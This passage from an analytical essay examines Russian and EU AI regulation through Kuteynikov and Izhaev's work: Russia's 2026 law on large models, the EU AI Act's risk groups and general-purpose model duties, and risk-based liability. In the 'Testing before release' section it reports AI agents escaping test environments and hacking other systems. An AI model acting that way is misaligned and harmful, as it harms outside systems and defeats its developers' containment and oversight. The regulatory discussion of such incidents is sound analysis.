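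The law applies only to large foundation models, which are general-purpose models, such as YandexGPT or ChatGPT, with at least a billion parameters (the internal values a model adjusts in training). Their results must also be comparable with a person's or better, which is close to the test Kuteynikov and his colleagues had rejected. Denuo points out that the law excludes specialised systems and computer vision. A program that runs a dam, scores borrowers or recognises faces will therefore usually not be covered, although these are the uses that worried Kuteynikov and his colleagues most.

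Within its scope, the law sorts models mainly by origin. A Russian developer must build a "sovereign" model entirely itself, while a "national" model may include foreign open-source components. Both must process requests in Russian-owned data centres inside the country and comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Their developers can receive state support. The government may also reserve certain uses for these models, and Thotahewage and Tarasenko expect it to begin with state information systems. That power could introduce some distinction by risk, but it would only control whose model an office uses, without regulating how carefully the office uses it.

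Developers of sovereign and national models must document their models' main parameters and limitations. This meets a small part of the authors' demand for transparency, but the documents are meant for assessing information security and do not help a person who wants to challenge a decision. Platforms and model providers must let users label AI-generated images and sound, but users do not have to do so.

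Liability is among the subjects left to later subordinate acts, according to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026). Such acts cannot override the Civil Code, so unless parliament amends the Code, the householders below the dam would still claim from its owner, as they would have in 2022.

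## From 2023: the EU's AI Act and its treatment of general-purpose models

After comparing foreign approaches in 2022, Kuteynikov and Izhaev examined the European one in detail in *Analysing Risk-Based Approach in the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, which they wrote in 2023 while the EU's institutions were still negotiating the text. The European Commission had proposed the law in April 2021, before foundation models, which can be adapted to many tasks, came into wide use. Kuteynikov and Izhaev asked whether a law that sorts AI systems by risk could deal with a model that has no fixed purpose.

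### Why the draft mattered to Russia

Russia's 2020 policy paper had endorsed a risk-based approach, and the EU draft showed in legal detail what one might look like. Russian developers would also have to comply with the draft's rules if they intended their systems' output to be used in the EU.

Kuteynikov and Izhaev also expected a "Brussels effect", in which EU rules shape the laws of other countries. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) contrasts this expectation with another theory, in which the AI Act is one approach among several and regulators respond to one another more openly. Russia has so far followed neither path closely. Its 2026 law on large models sorts them mainly by national origin, a criterion the EU's risk groups do not use.

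### The four risk groups

The draft divided AI systems into four groups:

- **Prohibited systems** included those that covertly manipulate people and cause substantial harm, exploit a person's age or disability, or score people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment.
- **High-risk systems** included safety components of regulated products and systems used in eight listed areas, such as education, biometrics and critical infrastructure.
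- **Limited-risk systems** had to be open about what they were. People had to know when they were dealing with a machine, and deepfakes generally had to carry a label.
- **Low-risk systems** had no special requirements, though the draft encouraged their developers to write voluntary codes of conduct.

Most of the detail concerned the high-risk group. The company that puts a system on the market, called the "provider", had to manage the system's risks, test its data, keep technical documents and make sure a person could control it. The system also had to log its own activity.

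Before selling the system, the provider had to complete a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the legal requirements. In most cases the provider would do this itself, but in a few an outside "notified body" would examine its quality management and technical documents. Kuteynikov and Izhaev thought some companies would choose the outside check voluntarily because customers would see it as a public agency's guarantee. That view overstates the check's value, since many notified bodies are private firms that the manufacturer pays.

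### One developer and one customer

Their main argument concerns who has to meet these requirements. The Commission's original draft focused on whoever put a finished system on the market. But the companies behind the most powerful foundation models usually keep them private and sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. The customer does not have the full code, the training data or the computers that run the model.

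Suppose a developer sells access to a language model, and a recruitment firm uses it to build a program that ranks job applicants. The firm puts the program on the market, so under the original draft it must show that the program is safe and fair. In testing, the firm finds that the program gives lower scores to women who have taken a career break. It can rewrite its instructions to the model or withdraw the program, but it cannot examine the training data to find the cause. If the developer later replaces the model, the firm will have to repeat its tests.

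Kuteynikov and Izhaev concluded that the law should set requirements for every stage of the life cycle, from development through deployment to application. In this example, the developer would test and document the model, the recruitment firm would test the ranking program, and employers would supervise its use.

The authors slightly overstate their case when they write that customers cannot improve or adjust the model, because they also mention that developers sell customisation. The recruitment firm might be able to "fine-tune" the model by training it further on the firm's own examples, which could reduce the bias without revealing its cause. The main argument still holds, because the firm would depend on the developer for information about the model.

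They also wanted requirements to vary with a system's autonomy. In 2023 they expected developers to use foundation models in the coming years to build agents that could take legally significant actions on a person's behalf. Agents that buy things for their users are now on sale. If the recruitment program began sending out job offers, it could commit an employer to a contract, but it would stay in the same risk group if groups were based on the area of use, because it would still be a hiring system.

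The proposal is less clear about which measures greater autonomy should require. Kuteynikov and Izhaev list supervised trials, outside audits, internal checks and company risk policies, but do not match them to particular levels of autonomy or stages of the life cycle.

### What the EU adopted

The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024 as Regulation 2024/1689. The Act kept the risk groups and added separate rules for "general-purpose AI models", its term for what the authors called foundation models. Under Article 53, a developer must document how it trained and tested its model and tell customers what the model can and cannot do. The Act treats access through an API as a way of placing a model on the market, so the developer in the example now has duties of its own.

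This closes much of the gap that Kuteynikov and Izhaev identified. The recruitment firm remains responsible for the ranking program, but it has a right to information that helps it comply. It still has no general right to make the developer correct the bias.

Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

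The authors had criticised a similar proposal by The Future Society, a think tank, to divide general-purpose systems into three tiers. They thought it had too few groups and relied too heavily on current technology. The second objection also applies to the Act, because a more efficient training method could produce an equally capable model with fewer calculations. The Commission can change the threshold and can designate a model that falls below it. It may consider the model's autonomy, among other factors, but the Act does not set a separate scale of duties for autonomous systems.

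Other scholars also saw a change of approach. In *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, Kutterer describes a move from "high" to "systemic" risk and warns that it is hard to match systemic risks to highly capable models. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) see a shift from reacting to technology towards acting in advance, but question whether the EU can enforce the rules and keep them current. In 2023 the research programme AlgoSoc had made the more basic objection that nobody can predict all the risks of releasing such versatile models. That is a good reason to keep checking a model after release, as a life-cycle approach would require.

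Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

The rules for high-risk systems are taking longer. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* argues that simplification should mean more precise rules and clearer responsibilities, not deregulation. Mondaq's *Europe's AI rulebook is taking shape but the technology is not waiting* reports that the EU's data protection bodies were unusually direct in criticising the proposal in February 2026, and warns that companies had to prepare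 without the guidance they needed to classify their systems.

The amendment to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, and added a ban on AI "nudification" apps, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The recruitment firm therefore has until December 2027 to meet its main duties, while the Commission can already enforce the developer's duties. Under the original draft, only the firm would have had such duties.

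### Testing before release

The Act still relies heavily on the moment when a company places a model on the market. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before that point, except testing in real-world conditions.

This exclusion became important in 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contained and tested their models. Some lawyers argued that the exclusion meant the law did not cover such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month, according to Reuters.

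Both sides could rely on the Act. Its exclusion for testing is broad, but Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to deal with risks from a model's *development* as well as from its sale and use. The companies could reply that Article 55 applies only to models already on the market. The Commission could argue that an agent attacking outside computers is operating in real-world conditions and so falls under the exception to the exclusion, though that exception seems designed for trials that a company has planned.

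The incidents strengthen the case for regulating development directly. Kuteynikov and Izhaev reached that conclusion because they were concerned about customers who could not inspect a model. They did not discuss whether a model might harm outsiders while its developer was still testing it, but requirements for the development stage could address both problems.

### Prohibitions, audits and access

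Kuteynikov and Izhaev wanted clear criteria for prohibited systems, so that developers knew the limits and officials could not ban products arbitrarily. They were particularly concerned about "subliminal techniques", which the draft did not define. Their example is a pair of smart glasses that openly shows pictures while covertly reading the wearer's eye movements, heartbeat and brain activity. The covert part is surveillance, not subliminal influence, but it could be used to time advertisements. It would be hard to prove which part had changed the wearer's behaviour.

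The adopted Act does not define the term either. The Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines give examples, such as images shown too briefly to notice. The Act also bans deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm, so a regulator will not always have to prove that a technique was subliminal.

Kuteynikov and Izhaev welcomed the European Parliament's decision to narrow the high-risk group. Under Parliament's text, a system in one of the listed areas would count as high-risk only if it posed a significant threat to life, safety or fundamental rights. They expected this to help business and innovation but did not estimate by how much. The adopted Act has a similar exception for systems that do minor or preparatory work. This exception does not cover programs that profile people, so the program that ranks applicants remains high-risk.

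They also approved of internal conformity assessment in most cases, a more lenient position than in their 2022 monograph, where they called for regular audits, some by a state body. Yet they cite Jakob Mökander and colleagues, who find outside audits necessary for effective verification and propose separate audits of the company's management, the model and its applications for large language models. Kuteynikov and Izhaev only partly resolve this tension, by suggesting that the most powerful systems may eventually need outside audits and a licence.

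The Act follows them on internal assessment for most systems in the listed areas. It does not require a licence for powerful models, but developers must notify the Commission when a model reaches the systemic-risk threshold. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 calls for outside evaluations of these models, with some exceptions.

Three other proposals concern data and access:

- **Training data.** The authors wanted people to be able to refuse the use of their data or property in training. The Act requires developers to respect copyright holders who opt out under EU copyright law. Someone whose concern is personal data must rely on the GDPR, which gives a right to object in some circumstances.
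- **Research.** They wanted developers to give scholars access so that independent experts could find faults early. The Commission can appoint experts to evaluate a model, but a researcher who suspects bias has no general right to examine it.
- **Open licences.** They wanted additional conditions for models that anyone can download, and they discussed a scheme that would prohibit open release of the most capable ones. The Act does almost the reverse. It relaxes documentation duties for open models unless they pose systemic risk, and it does not prohibit their release.

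The last two proposals are hard to combine. An open licence gives researchers the access the authors wanted, but a developer cannot recall a dangerous model once people have copied it. Limiting access to approved researchers would avoid this problem, although somebody would have to decide who qualifies.

### Risk or rights

Kuteynikov and Izhaev accepted the risk-based approach and tried to make it more flexible. They noted that legislators would have to revise the risk groups often as technology changed. They also cited a proposal by Claudio Novelli and colleagues to assess risk through concrete scenarios and then test whether the requirements are proportionate.

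In *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Martin Ebers doubts that the Act is truly risk-based and criticises it for using little empirical evidence, not comparing risks with benefits, and not classifying systems case by case. For example, a medical program might make dangerous mistakes but still save more patients than doctors could without it. A regulator that considers only the mistakes may keep the program off the market.

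Case-by-case classification would be more accurate, but companies would find it harder to know their duties in advance. Kuteynikov and Izhaev want both flexibility and clear criteria, but they do not say which should prevail when they conflict. A fixed list with a documented way to challenge a classification would give companies some certainty and still allow mistakes to be corrected.

Daniel Leufer and Fanny Hidvegi, who work on digital rights, object from the opposite direction and prefer a law based on rights. A rejected applicant has suffered discrimination whether or not her case belonged to a high-risk category, and the program's benefits to others do not remove her right to equal treatment. Risk is a poor basis for deciding who may complain, though it helps an authority that cannot inspect every system decide which to inspect first. The Act partly combines the two approaches. Article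 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but only if the decision used a listed high-risk system.

### Liability by level of risk

*Artificial Intelligence Systems and Non-Contractual Civil Liability*, which Izhaev and Kuteynikov published in *Lex Russica* in June 2024, applies risk groups to compensation. The paper is Kuteynikov's latest known work. His author note lists him as head of Tyumen's laboratory on social and legal approaches to AI and robotics.

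They proposed that developers of prohibited or high-risk systems should be strictly liable for harm. For low-risk systems, only a party at fault would pay. Their monograph had instead placed strict liability on whoever had the most control, usually the operator. Under the new proposal, the flooded householders in the monograph's dam example would claim from the developer of the AI system.

They had already objected to making owners liable, and they added that owner liability would not make the systems safer and might deter people from buying them. This argument is less convincing for the dam, where the owner's choices affected safety. If only the developer had to pay, the owner would have less reason to take care.

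Foundation models would count as low-risk by default. If a company fine-tuned one for a high-risk product, strict liability could fall on that company or on the model's developer, depending on the circumstances. The rejected job applicant would therefore still have to work out which company to sue. The default is also hard to reconcile with the paper's reason for fault-based liability for low-risk systems, which is that they will be simpler and less autonomous. Foundation models are often complex, and companies build agents on them.

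The article is also inconsistent about who must prove fault or its absence. It first relies on the rule in Russian law that a defendant must prove it was not at fault, but later states that the victim would have to prove fault. The first rule would help victims much more, especially when the company holds all the technical records.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, instead makes software manufacturers strictly liable for certain kinds of harm caused by defects, whatever the system's risk group. Victims must generally prove the defect, though courts can presume one in some complex cases. Under the Russian proposal, victims of high-risk systems would not have to prove a defect.

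Liability also remains under discussion in Russia. Alongside the 2026 law on large models, experts have published a draft law on the safe use of AI systems, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Закон для нейросети* (2026). The draft would set additional requirements for manufacturers and operators and divide responsibility for AI systems' mistakes.
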